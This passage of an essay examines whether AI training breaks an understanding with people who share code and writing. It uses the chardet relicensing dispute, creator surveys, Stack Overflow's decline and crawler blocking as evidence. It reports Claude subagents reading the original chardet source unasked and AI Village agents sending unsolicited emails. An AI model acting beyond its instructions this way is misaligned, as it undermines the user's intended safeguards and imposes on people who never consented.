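The Conservancy asked Microsoft and GitHub in June 2021 for legal references to support that position, and he says they provided none. It also asked why Microsoft hadn't trained Copilot on its own proprietary code, such as Office, if training raised no licensing concerns, and they had no immediate answer. Microsoft could have had other reasons for leaving out its own code, such as protecting trade secrets, so the lack of an answer doesn't prove that training breaks the GPL. But the question is a fair test of whether Microsoft would apply the same standard to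 its own code.

Kühn admitted that copyleft's supporters are in an awkward position, because most of them dislike strong copyright but copyleft gets its force from copyright. He wanted them to claim everything that copyright might cover until a court or legislature said otherwise, because he expected proprietary companies to exploit any concession without making one in return. He also thought that only a court could settle the question. Terms.Law reported that by late 2025 the Conservancy, the Free Software Foundation and the Open Source Initiative were cautious about asking a court to rule that the GPL extends to models. Their caution is understandable, since a defeat would hurt every author who relies on copyleft.

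The Free Software Foundation's statements in 2026 concerned particular cases. In March, the same month the foundation complained to Anthropic about the Stallman biography, its executive director, Zoë Kooyman, commented on a Python library called chardet. She said there was "nothing 'clean'" about a language model that has ingested the code it is asked to reimplement (quoted in *AI can rewrite open source code*, 2026).

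### The chardet rewrite

Chardet is a software library that guesses a text file's character encoding, the scheme that turns its bytes into letters, when the file doesn't record it. Mark Pilgrim created the library in 2006 by porting code from Mozilla, and released it under the LGPL, a weaker relative of the GPL. The LGPL lets closed programs use a library, but anyone who distributes a modified version of the library has to keep it under the LGPL. Pilgrim left public internet life in 2011. Dan Blanchard has maintained chardet since 2012, and people now download it more than 130 million times a month.

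Blanchard wanted chardet to join Python's standard library, which comes with the language, but its LGPL licence prevented this. He couldn't change the licence alone because others also held rights in the code. Debian's copyright file for an older version lists Netscape, the Mozilla Foundation, Pilgrim and another maintainer, Ian Cordasco, alongside Blanchard. In 2021, Blanchard wrote that he would relicense chardet if he could (Corbet, 2026, *The relicensing of chardet*).

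In February 2026, Blanchard had Anthropic's Claude write a replacement in five days. In *chardet rewrite controversy*, he gives the licence and performance as motives. Version 6 was more accurate than its predecessor but processed only 11 files a second, down from 55. He released version 7.0.0 under the MIT licence on 2 March. chardet's *Changelog* described it as a ground-up rewrite that ran up to 41 times as fast as version 6 and kept the same name and interface, so existing programs could switch without changes.

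Two days later, Pilgrim reappeared and posted an objection on the project's GitHub page, which Willison (2026) quotes at length in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*. Pilgrim thanked the maintainers but said they had no right to relicense the project, because modified LGPL code has to stay under the LGPL. He said their claim that the new version was a complete rewrite was irrelevant, since they had had "ample exposure" to the original, and that adding "a fancy code generator" didn't give them any more rights.

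Blanchard agreed that he knew the old code very well. He replied that keeping people away from the original is only a way of making sure the new code isn't derived from it, and that he could show that it wasn't by measuring the result.

### How similar are the two versions?

Blanchard compared versions of chardet with two plagiarism detectors. JPlag ignores formatting and variable names, so renaming variables doesn't affect its results. Copydetect looks for fingerprints, or short samples of code, that the files share.

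| Versions compared | JPlag average | JPlag maximum | Copydetect average | Copydetect maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.0 and 5.2.0 | 99.08% | 99.11% | 93.75% | 100% |
| 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | 3.30% | 80.05% | 67.35% | 100% |
| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.04% | 1.30% | 3.30% | 59.21% |
| 1.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.50% | 0.65% | 0% | 0% |

He also used the project's version history to count the lines Pilgrim had written, and found 7,188 in version 1.0, 1,207 in version 6 and none in version 7.

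The JPlag averages are less informative than they look. Versions 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 score only 3.3%, although Blanchard says the detection code carried over unchanged and version 6 was still a derivative. The average was low because he had added so much other code. The maximum is a better guide, and it is very low for version 7. JPlag found three short matches: import statements, the setup for command-line options, and two lists that shared only commas and short values. Copydetect's 59% came from a three-line file that starts the program.

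These figures show that hardly any of the old text survives, but a program can be derivative without sharing text. Corbet points out that a translation of chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language, would also score low on similarity, and most people would still call it derived from the original. US courts can also compare a program's structure, after setting aside ideas, facts and standard techniques. Blanchard has a good argument that the structure is different, because the old program ran dozens of detectors in parallel and picked the most confident one, while the new one passes each file through twelve stages that gradually eliminate candidates.

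Blanchard had told Pilgrim that he started in an empty repository with no access to the old source, but the logs he later published show that he asked Claude to consult three old files, which he had written almost entirely himself. Then, on 27 February, Claude's subagents (extra instances of the model that handle parts of a task) read the old program's 567-line main detector file without being asked. Blanchard admits that this was the exposure he had been trying to avoid. In his defence, the new detection engine was already finished by then, and the version history attributes 510 of the old file's lines to him.

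Claude had also learned about chardet in training. When Blanchard asked it to describe the old program from memory, it explained the design in detail but left out several detectors and invented names for things that had no names.

Richard Fontana, who helped write the LGPL's third version, said he saw no basis for concluding that version 7 of chardet had to be under the LGPL, because nobody had identified any protected material that survived in it. In *The Chardet Controversy*, the licensing lawyer Meeker calls this probably the right analysis of the copyright question. The Build's *You never actually own a project* says instead that Pilgrim is right. No court has ruled on the question.

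Pilgrim's argument from exposure seems too broad. If knowing the old code barred people from writing a replacement, the volunteers who had done most for a project could not write one. Willison mentions a comment to this effect and leans towards thinking the rewrite is legitimate.

The name is a better ground for complaint. ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* argues that if the code is independent, it should have its own identity. Blanchard kept the name so that millions of users would get a faster program without switching. That was considerate, but it meant he presented version 7 to users as the next chardet while telling Pilgrim it was an unrelated work. People who had contributed to chardet under the LGPL could reasonably have expected the next version to keep that licence. Fontana, who defended the rewrite's legality, added that he wouldn't have chosen the MIT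 licence himself.

Chardet is a poor example of taking without giving back, though, because Blanchard had worked on it for more than a decade and gave the new version to everybody. The new licence did remove the guarantee that future improvements would be shared, so a company can now improve chardet, sell the result and keep its changes secret. Blanchard later replaced the MIT licence with 0BSD, which doesn't require people to keep a copyright notice. He says this avoids the question of whether anyone can hold copyright in AI-written code.

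### Clean rooms and the history of Unix

In a traditional clean-room rewrite, one team studies a program and writes a specification of what it does. Another team, which has never seen the code, writes a new program from the specification. Compaq did this in 1982 to reproduce IBM's BIOS, the software that starts a personal computer. The law doesn't require the separation, but keeping the teams apart gives a company good evidence that nobody copied. Blanchard followed the method only loosely. He wrote the specification and Claude wrote the code, but both had already been exposed to the original code.

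Salvatore Sanfilippo, writing as antirez, thinks that people who protest against such rewrites have forgotten where free software came from. In the 1980s and 1990s, GNU's programmers rewrote the tools of Unix, a proprietary operating system, and many of today's critics cheered. Stallman asked them to work from the tools' behaviour without looking at the source code. He also wanted each new tool to be noticeably different, for instance faster or with more features, both to improve it and to help defend against any claim of copying in court. Sanfilippo guesses that many of the programmers had seen Unix code anyway.

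Linux has a similar history. Linus Torvalds knew the source code of Minix, a small Unix-like system with a restrictive licence, and Minix's author, Andrew Tanenbaum, had himself seen Unix's code. When Tanenbaum criticised Linux, he attacked its design and didn't accuse Torvalds of infringing copyright. Sanfilippo concludes that rewriting was always fair and that AI has only made it much faster and cheaper. He adds that large companies could always afford to rewrite other people's software, and that small groups can now do the same to the companies' software.

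This history is a good answer to anyone who thinks rewriting a program is wrong in itself, but it is less convincing about reciprocity. Unix's owners had not offered their code to the public on condition that people share improvements, so GNU's programmers weren't evading such a condition. Someone who rewrites a copyleft program to escape its licence was offered free code on that condition, and wants the benefit of other people's design without meeting it. Sanfilippo replies that we should apply rules whether or not we like the results. A court should treat Blanchard and GNU that way, but people judging fairness can also consider what the original authors asked for.

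The falling cost of replacing licensed code may matter more than any court ruling. Reed Smith's *Clean room coding in the age of AI* explains that a rigorous clean-room process could take months or years of engineering, so companies usually found it cheaper to accept a licence's terms. The GNU Project's strategy with Readline relied on this. Programmers had already weakened that strategy by writing substitutes by hand, including Sanfilippo's linenoise. If an AI tool can produce a substitute in days, even a perfectly enforceable licence gives the original developers little bargaining power.

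Blanchard concedes that easy rewriting is "genuinely disruptive" to copyleft. Meeker is less impressed by the technique. Whoever rewrites a program then has to maintain it and win users' trust, which she thinks usually costs more than complying with the licence. Maintenance and trust are real obstacles for a large system such as a database, but probably small ones for a library that reads dates.

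Some programmers are still moving towards copyleft. Asahi Linux, which lets people run Linux on Apple's recent computers, announced in November 2026 that it would move all its code from the MIT licence to the GPL. According to Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026), the project said people had copied its unfinished code without credit or rewritten it with AI to hide where it came from. It said the MIT licence explicitly allowed this, but that licence requires copies to keep the copyright notice. The GPL's source-code requirement may make copying easier to spot, but it won't prevent the kind of rewrite Blanchard did. The switch also makes the code less useful to OpenBSD, an operating system that depends on Asahi's work and prefers permissive licences.

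### Licences that try to reach the model

If existing licences don't cover models trained on the code, authors could write new ones. *The Case for Contextual Copyleft* (Shanklin, Hine and colleagues, 2025) makes the most developed proposal, a Contextual Copyleft AI licence (CCAI) that would extend copyleft from training data to the models trained on it. The Drop Times' *Open Source AI Debate Moves Toward Provenance and Reproducibility* reports that a journal published the paper in February 2026, and that Yale University's news service covered it that June as a proposal from the university's Digital Ethics Center.

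The proposal would treat a model trained on CCAI code as a derivative work. Its developer would have to make key information about the architecture and training data freely available, according to Digital Watch's *Yale proposal targets transparency gap in AI development*. This would go further than publishing the parameters. Companies sometimes do that and call the model "open" while keeping its training data secret. Shanklin and colleagues hope the licence would encourage more open models and give programmers more control. They accept that people can misuse open models directly, for example to write scam emails, and think the licence would need separate regulation alongside it.

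*Хватит халявы* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the paper, says the paper describes the CCAI licence as legally feasible only if courts don't treat training as fair use. In that case, CCAI would attach a condition to training, which the GPL doesn't do because it lets people copy code privately without sharing anything.

*Share Alike and ML*, a legal report on share-alike terms, lists three difficulties under European law. An author has to trace where copyright-relevant uses happened during and after training, show that the result counts as an adaptation, and deal with the EU's exceptions for automated analysis. To enforce CCAI against a commercial developer in the EU, an author would probably also have to opt out of the relevant exception in machine-readable form.

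It is unclear whether CCAI would count as open source. The Open Source Initiative adds a licence to its approved list only after a formal review (Robertson, 2026, *How do open source licenses work, and what do they leave out?*). Supporters could say that CCAI lets anyone train a model for any purpose and, like the GPL, only requires them to share the result. Critics could say that it places a burden on AI training that it places on no other use. They could also cite the rule that an open-source licence must not restrict other software distributed alongside the program, since a model's training data includes millions of works by other people.

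The outcome may depend on whether a model is a derivative work. In the argument over Remind, Fontana accepted a notice that applied the GPL to models only if the law already treats them as derivative. A CCAI licence that stayed within that limit would look like ordinary copyleft, while one that went further would use a licence to control something copyright doesn't cover. In a comment below Corbet's article, Remind's author admitted that they knew of no legal and effective way to stop people from using AI to strip a licence from code.

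inno3, a French consultancy, is attempting something narrower. It has drafted a note that authors could add to an existing open-source licence to clarify how it applies to AI models. It revised the draft in June 2026 after comments from the Free Software Foundation and lawyers in the European foundation's network. Under the revised draft, how the licence applies depends on what the copyright holders decided to bundle together. This could help when a developer ships a program with a model inside it, but it doesn't obviously cover a company that trained its own model on somebody else's code.

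Even an enforceable, approved version of CCAI would let companies comply easily by leaving the code out of their training data, as OPEN-1B's developers already do with copyleft code. That would satisfy a programmer who wants her work kept out of closed models, but not one who hoped to get an open model in return.

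## Do creators and the public think an understanding was broken?

On Bicchieri's account of norms, AI companies broke no norm if hardly anyone thought they owed creators something. Opinion surveys are therefore direct evidence of whether there was a norm to break, though poor evidence of whether training infringes copyright. The ideal survey would ask people who released their work freely what they expect of AI companies and what they think others expect. Researchers have mostly asked simpler questions, often of people who sell their work.

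### The public and the people who build AI

Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, compared the general public with practitioners, people who research or build AI for a living. They collected 336 responses in 2025. After filtering, which included removing practitioners who rated their own knowledge of AI below the middle of a five-point scale, 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public remained. They asked whether companies should be allowed to train models on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders. Among the public, 90% were against this and 4% in favour. Among practitioners, 64% were against and 31% in favour.

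Loakman and Lin see a possible conflict of interest among practitioners, who can work faster and may earn more if they don't have to track down copyright holders. Nearly two thirds of the practitioners who replied still opposed training without consent, which makes it harder for AI developers to say that only people outside their field hold this norm. But about two thirds of these practitioners were academics, so the result is weaker evidence about views at the companies that train the largest models.

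The survey's recruitment methods limit what we can conclude from it. Loakman and Lin emailed lists at a British university, posted on social media and Reddit, approached contacts in industry, used the website SurveySwap, and asked everyone to pass the survey on. Most respondents lived in Europe, and over half were born between 1981 and 1996. People who answer a questionnaire about AI probably have stronger feelings about it than those who don't. A more representative sample probably wouldn't show a majority in favour, but the share against could easily be lower than 90%.

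*Precarity and Solidarity* (Lamb, Brown and Grossman, 2024), a survey of 137 people who had been paid for fiction, shows how much recruitment can affect results. Lamb, a fiction writer who is openly queer and disabled, advertised the survey on Bluesky and in writers' chat groups. Of the respondents, 63% identified as LGBTQ+ and 62% as disabled or neurodivergent, compared with 12% and 11% in a larger survey by the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation (though the two surveys' disability questions differed). Among the writers who were both queer and disabled, 72% called the effects of generative AI very negative, compared with 52% of the rest. Lamb and colleagues could detect this difference because they had asked about both characteristics, but other surveys may be skewed by characteristics that nobody asked about.

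Loakman and Lin's question was about "public data" under copyright, which includes newspaper articles, blog essays and the date library under its MIT licence. A respondent could reasonably count that licence as explicit consent, so the 90% figure is most relevant to the unlicensed essay and much less so to open-source code.

More than half of the public respondents also used chatbots in their free time. Their opposition to training without consent may be sincere, but they don't seem to be punishing the companies that do it, and those companies have little to fear from disapproval if customers keep using their products.

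### People who create for a living

For *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven artists and designers, six writers and seven programmers for about an hour each. They recruited participants through their own contacts and on Fiverr, a website for hiring freelancers, and asked them about consent, credit and compensation, which campaigners often demand together.

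Almost all the interviewees wanted companies to ask before training on their work. The exceptions were employees who thought the decision belonged to their employer. Everyone wanted compensation, though many employees considered their salary enough while they remained in the job. Only some wanted credit. One writer thought nobody would recognise her name, some employees thought credit should go to the company, and others didn't want people to associate them with whatever a model might produce. A product designer said he would be furious if a far-right group made images with a model trained on his work.

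This is almost the reverse of what sharing communities asked for. Open-source licences, Wikipedia and Stack Overflow all require some form of credit, and none of them requires payment. The difference is unsurprising, since Kyi and colleagues chose people who earn their living from creative work, and much of that work belongs to employers or clients. We therefore can't use their answers to work out what a volunteer expected when she published a software library.

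The interviewees distinguished between their jobs and their personal projects. The same designer didn't much care what happened to his work for the company, but said he would be "mad" if somebody profited from training on things he had made for himself. People who release code or essays for free are often sharing personal projects. His reaction suggests they may object to training more strongly than professionals do, even though they never charged anyone.

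One software engineer was fairly comfortable with companies training on his code because the tools weren't yet powerful, but said he would be much more reluctant if the tools began to threaten his job prospects. Coding tools have improved enormously since then. His answer also shows how easily people can confuse whether a company is allowed to use their work with whether they will like the results.

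Artists disagree about money more than the interviews suggest. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) tabulates 252 artists' answers to a question about what compensation would be fair. The two most popular answers involved no payment, with 22% wanting none as long as nobody used the work for profit and 20% willing to donate it freely. About 35% in total chose a fee, a share of revenue or a tax on AI. The artists agreed much more about disclosure, with 81% saying that companies should have to reveal in detail what they train on. The 22% who ruled out use for profit seem similar to the many Flickr photographers who let people use their pictures with credit but barred commercial use.

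Gero, Desai and colleagues (2025) interviewed 33 writers for *Creative Writers' Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models* and found that they worried more about imbalances of power than about the technology itself. According to a summary hosted by the Harvard Library Innovation Lab, the writers were concerned about a lack of respect, the effects on their industry, and their lack of say over how companies use their writing. The complaint about respect comes closest to an accusation that an understanding was broken. A writer can lose income to a competitor who treated her fairly, but if she feels disrespected, she presumably thinks someone ignored what they owed her. She might feel this way even if no understanding had ever existed.

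### People who give their work away

The best survey of programmers is *Developer Perspectives on Licensing and Copyright Issues Arising from Generative AI*, by Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2025). They emailed 30,659 people who had followed, copied or contributed to at least one of 30 GitHub projects related to AI coding tools. The survey ran for six weeks from January 2024 and received 574 complete and valid responses, from fewer than 2% of those emailed.

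The 554 respondents who knew about AI coding tools were asked how they would feel if they learned that someone had used their code to train such a tool without their permission.

| Answer | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely displeased | 51 | 9% |
| Somewhat displeased | 106 | 19% |
| Neither | 225 | 41% |
| Somewhat pleased | 112 | 20% |
| Extremely pleased | 60 | 11% |

Slightly more were pleased than displeased, and the largest group didn't mind either way. This looks very different from Loakman and Lin's result, but the surveys asked different things. Someone can be indifferent about her own code and still think that companies should ask permission. The samples also probably lean in opposite directions. Stalnaker and colleagues sought out people interested in AI coding tools, and 90% of those familiar with the tools already used them in their work.

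The written comments are more useful than the totals, because the question didn't distinguish code people had released from code they had kept private. Respondents generally accepted training on their open-source code, and some were flattered by it. They were much less happy about training on proprietary code. One would be happy for a company to train on code he had released under a BSD licence, because he considered the licence implicit permission, but would be displeased if he had given no permission. Another was fine with a company training on his MIT-licensed projects. These programmers apparently thought their licences already covered training.

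Others thought the companies owed them something. One said he would feel "wronged" if his code was free and the model trained on it was not. Another wanted free credits or computing time for everyone whose code a big company had used. Eight respondents mentioned respecting licence terms, including credit and sharing back. But only eleven commented on payment, and four of those said open-source developers didn't need it or had waived it. So few comments can show that both expectations exist, but not how common they are.

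Stalnaker and colleagues also asked who should own code that an AI tool writes, and let people choose more than one answer. The most common answer was nobody, at 44%, while 28% chose the people whose code had trained the model and only 9% chose the company that made the model. These answers give some weak support to the idea that what comes out of a shared stock of code should go back into it. The support is weak because the question was about the tool's output, and it is the model that companies keep closed.

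Credit matters a lot to some open-source programmers, even when they accept that companies will train on their code. Tunney (2024), who has released a lot of open-source software, complained that Claude could not identify what she had written but had retained the fact that she attended a protest on Wall Street 13 years earlier. She called her programs "gifts" and suspected that AI developers strip out authors' names as personal information. She mainly objects that people who ask a model about her won't learn what she has contributed.

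More recent research on open source mostly covers whether people may use AI tools. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) examined the AI policies of popular open-source projects and found that 83.3% permit or encourage contributors to use AI, while 14.9% forbid it. This doesn't show that 83.3% approve of training, because a maintainer can allow a useful tool and still resent the way a company built it. A few projects do link their rules on AI use to how the models were trained. *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025) quotes the maintainer of the Shoelace project, who asks contributors not to submit AI-generated code, partly because of doubts about which code the models were trained on and under what licences. Such requests impose a small penalty on AI companies, which helps to sustain a norm.

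There is a similar gap in the evidence on Wikipedia's editors, whose views on training would be especially useful because they have written so much freely released text. *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) reports 16 interviews with editors, but the planned questions were about using language models on Wikipedia and how people and AI might work together, not about companies training on its articles.

Fan fiction offers clearer evidence about writing that people share for free. Its writers post new stories about other authors' characters on sites such as Archive of Our Own. They already rely on an unwritten understanding, because they usually borrow the characters without permission and by custom don't sell the stories. *FicSim* (2025) reports that fan communities were dismayed to learn that Common Crawl's web archive included some of their stories. It also cites a 2023 Authors Guild survey in which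 96% of authors opposed training on their work without explicit consent, but the Guild mostly represents people who publish for money.

*FicSim* uses fan fiction to test how well software judges similarity between long stories. The researchers wrote to each author, explained the project, and let authors withdraw. After talking to members of fan communities, they promised not to train models on the stories and required anyone else who used the dataset to promise the same. They evidently thought posting a story for anyone to read didn't settle what researchers could do with it. Asking is far easier for a small dataset than for a billion web pages, but their promise shows they took the writers' objection to training seriously.

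### Thank-you messages at Christmas

On Christmas Day 2025, Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go and UTF-8, the standard way to encode text on the web, received an email thanking him for more than four decades of contributions to computing. An AI agent had written it using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and Pike responded with a furious post on Bluesky. Rich Hickey, who created the programming language Clojure, got a similar message signed "Claude Haiku 4.5" and published a sarcastic letter of thanks to the AI industry.

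Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, traced the email Pike received to AI Village, a project in which the nonprofit Sage sets goals for a group of AI agents and lets them work on their own. The goal that day was to do random acts of kindness. Some people blamed Anthropic, which had no part in running the project. Sage then told its agents to stop sending unsolicited emails.

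Pike's original post didn't mention AI training, although people who dislike training could easily cite both replies as evidence that famous programmers feel betrayed. He was angry about damage to the planet, spending on equipment, harm to society, and a machine thanking him for making software simpler. He complained separately that companies had trained AI on data he had helped to produce "without attribution or compensation", according to Slashdot's *Rob Pike Angered by 'AI Slop' Spam Sent By Agent Experiment*. The original post received 6,900 likes, but we can't count them as support for his complaint about training.

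Pike's complaint about training also combines two requests, one for credit and one for money. Go has a permissive licence, so the request for credit fits its terms better than the request for money. But Pike has co-written books that people buy, and he may reasonably expect payment for those. He didn't say which work he meant.

Hickey, in *Thanks AI!*, gives twelve mock reasons for gratitude. The first is that AI companies pirated "the entire historical output of creative humanity" and then claimed to own it. This resembles the complaint that companies take from the commons and keep the results closed, but it is about everyone's creative work. He doesn't mention the licence of Clojure, his programming language, or what he expected when he released it. His other eleven reasons include higher electricity bills, fewer jobs for beginners, worse customer service, and an internet full of low-quality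 AI writing. Most of these complaints would still apply to a company that paid every creator whose work it used.

The email to Pike accurately named and praised his work, giving him more credit than most programmers get from a chatbot's answers, but it made him angrier. Willison thought thank-you notes from AI systems can't feel meaningful, and this seems true of credit more generally. Programmers who want their names kept with their code usually want other people to notice it, and an automated compliment doesn't help with that.

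Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* is sympathetic to Pike but notes that he designed an early text generator himself. More than four decades ago, his program used statistics from other people's posts to generate messages for an online discussion group, and it fooled many readers. A small joke is very different from a commercial product, but the program suggests that he doesn't object to every machine that recombines what people have written in public.

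### Disliking a use and relying on its absence

Suppose the date library's author hates online gambling and discovers that a casino uses her code. Her licence allows it, and her dislike alone doesn't show that the casino broke an understanding with her. She would have a better case against an AI company if she had chosen the MIT licence because she trusted users to keep her name with her code, and would otherwise have kept it private. She would then have relied on that norm when she decided to publish.

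Hardly any of the surveys ask about this. The closest thing to a claim that creators relied on such an understanding comes from one response to a 2025 survey. *What Makes Code Generation Ethically Sourced?* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 32 people, most of them researchers, including six who had asked for their code to be removed from The Stack, a large collection of permissively licensed code for training models. One respondent wrote that companies should train only on code that developers volunteer, and should leave out even MIT-licensed code released "before the proliferation of LLMs". This person evidently thought an old permission shouldn't cover a use the developers couldn't have foreseen, but didn't say they would have chosen a different licence or published less if they had known about that use.

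Xu and colleagues emailed 50 people who had asked for their code to be removed, and six replied. These six had selected themselves twice, by opting out and by answering a survey about ethics. Three of them wanted companies to get consent before training. Elsewhere in the survey, two respondents said they didn't care where a tool's code came from as long as it worked. Before seeing the researchers' list of ethical issues, 47% of all respondents mentioned licences or copyright, 22% mentioned acknowledging sources, and 19% mentioned consent. Only three of the 32 brought up paying people whose work was used as training data.

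Hindsight is another problem. Someone who published a library in 2012 and is asked about it today already knows what language models can do, and may sincerely remember expectations she never had. She may also be wrong about what others expect, as the Oregon landlords were about their peers. A survey could reduce both problems by asking programmers who published before 2021 why they chose their licence, whether they would now choose differently, and how they think other programmers would answer. It could also ask engineers at AI companies the same questions, since their expectations matter just as much if the norm is supposed to bind their employers.

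## Are people sharing less, and are AI companies giving back?

Records of what people published aren't distorted by hindsight, but they rarely show why anyone stopped. A programmer might answer fewer questions in public because she resents AI companies, because people now take those questions to a chatbot, or because she had been losing interest for years. Only resentment would suggest that she thinks somebody broke an understanding with her. The size of a drop in sharing therefore doesn't reliably show how much of it is a reaction to AI training.

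### Questions people no longer ask in public

Stack Overflow users asked 1,442 new questions in July 2026, according to a count from the site's public database reported by PPC Land (2026). That is just over 1% of the monthly average for 2022, the year ChatGPT came out.

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
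| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

The count leaves out deleted questions, so it probably understates how many were asked in the early years. It also leaves out people who use the archive without posting, and there may still be plenty of them.

Stack Overflow was shrinking long before ChatGPT. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of the decline to around 2014, and the yearly total fell by 39% between 2016 and 2022. In one sample of 968 posts by new users, 49% were closed, got no response or were downvoted without explanation. Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, points out that moderators also went on strike in 2023 and that the site changed its policy on AI-written content, so AI alone can't explain everything that happened after 2022.

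del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, tried to isolate ChatGPT's effect. They compared weekly posts on Stack Overflow, counting both questions and answers, with posts on four similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were Stack Overflow's Russian-language version and a Chinese equivalent, because ChatGPT wasn't officially available in Russia or China. The others were forums for mathematics, which ChatGPT was bad at in those days. Activity on the five sites had moved roughly in step during 2022, so any extra fall at Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release was probably due to ChatGPT.

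Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 within six months. Relative to the comparison sites, activity was down about 25% by the end of that period and 15% on average over it. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues consider 25% a lower bound, since ChatGPT probably drew some people away from the comparison sites too. The same comparison wouldn't work for 2026, because AI models have become excellent at mathematics, so the maths forums are no longer a safe benchmark.

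*The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* found a similar drop in questions on Stack Overflow, but no effect on Reddit forums about overlapping topics. People apparently kept talking to each other online but took their practical problems elsewhere.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, looked at which questions disappeared. They had an AI system grade 54,600 questions as basic, intermediate or advanced. The questions came from the two years before ChatGPT's release and the three years after it. Basic questions fell from an average of a third of the total before the release to about 7% three years later, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. They conclude that complex knowledge persists. This is true of its share of questions, but the total has shrunk so much that people must be asking far fewer advanced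 questions too.

The easy questions disappeared mainly from topics already discussed at length on the site. This links the decline to training, since models tend to do best on subjects with plenty of training data. Volunteers' answers helped build the product that replaced their site, a bitter outcome for anyone who spent years writing them.

The collapse of Stack Overflow is weak evidence that contributors felt betrayed. Someone who asks a chatbot how to sort a list used to post such questions because she needed an answer, and now she gets one in seconds, with no risk of having her question closed as a duplicate. She would have had the same reason to switch even if OpenAI had paid and credited every contributor whose answers it used. The collapse does show that the shared stock of answers has stopped growing much. That hurts people who would have found her exchange later, because it now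 stays in a private chat.

Such a decline isn't inevitable in economic theory. *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?* models people who contribute to a public good and an AI system that learns from them and makes similar contributions. The people respond by contributing things that take more effort, and overall quality rises. This result depends on the AI system's contributions being added to the public good. The model doesn't describe what happened at Stack Overflow, because the site banned AI-written posts soon after ChatGPT appeared and most chatbot answers are never made public.

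### Photographers who learned about a dataset

Better evidence about training itself comes from Unsplash, where photographers let anyone use their pictures for free and don't require credit. In 2020 the site released 25,000 of those pictures as a dataset that companies could use to train AI. Alexander Staub and four other researchers compared photographers whose work was in the dataset with similar photographers whose work wasn't. Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on* summarises the results.

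Before the release, photographers in the dataset behaved like those outside it. Afterwards, those in the dataset uploaded about 40% fewer new images than the others and were more likely to leave Unsplash. The reaction was stronger among professionals than amateurs, and among people with more pictures in the dataset. Over three years, the release reduced the variety of new images on the site by an estimated 4%.

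Both groups faced the same competition from image generators, so competition doesn't easily explain why one withdrew more than the other. The reaction also began before Stable Diffusion and similar tools became widely available in August 2022, although it grew stronger then. These people had already agreed to let strangers, including businesses, use their work for free. If they had thought "free to use" covered everything, being included in one more collection shouldn't have bothered them.

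We don't know what did bother them, because the researchers didn't ask. Affected photographers were three times as likely to join Unsplash+, a paid service that keeps pictures out of AI training. Some may have wanted to avoid training, while others may have realised that their pictures were worth money. They didn't post significantly more on Instagram, so they weren't just moving their free work elsewhere. Some of their annoyance may have been with Unsplash, which had released the dataset, rather than with AI developers.

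The effect of training is much harder to separate out on DeviantArt, an art-sharing site. After AI images arrived, digital artists who didn't use AI published 21% fewer works relative to people who make crafts by hand. They may have published less because they objected to training, but they were also competing with many generated pictures.

### Sites that turn crawlers away

Website owners can refuse AI companies access to their text without publishing less. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) audited 14,000 web domains behind large collections of training text, including one called C4. According to *terms.txt* (2026), hardly any of that text was off limits to AI crawlers in April 2023. A year later, restrictions covered at least 5% of C4 and at least 28% of the text from its most important and best-maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4, but many sites' terms contradicted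 their robots.txt files, which makes it hard to blame a company for misreading those owners' wishes.

Later audits counted sites rather than text, so their percentages aren't comparable with these. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that in August and September 2025, 10.6% of the million most popular websites fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, and 9.1% fully blocked Anthropic's ClaudeBot. According to research summarised in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), the rush to add restrictions has slowed, and a small but growing number of sites explicitly invite AI crawlers.

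Site owners seem to object somewhat more to training than to chatbots that look up pages. Of the million sites, 6.5% blocked the crawler that fetches pages to answer ChatGPT users' questions, about four percentage points fewer than blocked the training crawler. We would expect this difference if owners care about getting something back, since a fetched page can earn a link. But the difference is small, and nearly nine in ten popular sites didn't fully block even the training crawler.

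Some of the blocking is about money. News outlets have blocked every major AI crawler except the one from a company that pays them. Other restrictions may not be the site owner's idea. Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for many sites, announced that it would add a line about search and AI use to the robots.txt files it manages for customers, some of whom have probably never considered whether to restrict AI use.

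People can read a page just as easily after its owner blocks GPTBot, so these sites haven't withdrawn from the knowledge commons the way the photographers did. They may still be keeping out people they would like to help, because *Consent in Crisis* warns that the restrictions also affect academic researchers and non-commercial AI projects. Companies can also ignore the restrictions. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to fetch pages from sites that had blocked its official crawler.

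### Fewer readers and more crawlers

Even a site that welcomes crawlers can lose human visitors. The Pew Research Center recorded 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025. These adults clicked on an ordinary search result 8% of the time when Google showed an AI summary and 15% of the time when it didn't. Pew didn't claim that the summaries caused the difference, and the kinds of search that produce summaries may lead to fewer clicks anyway. A later randomised experiment with 1,065 people gives firmer evidence. According to PPC Land, the summaries cut clicks to other sites by 39.8% without making people more satisfied with their searches.

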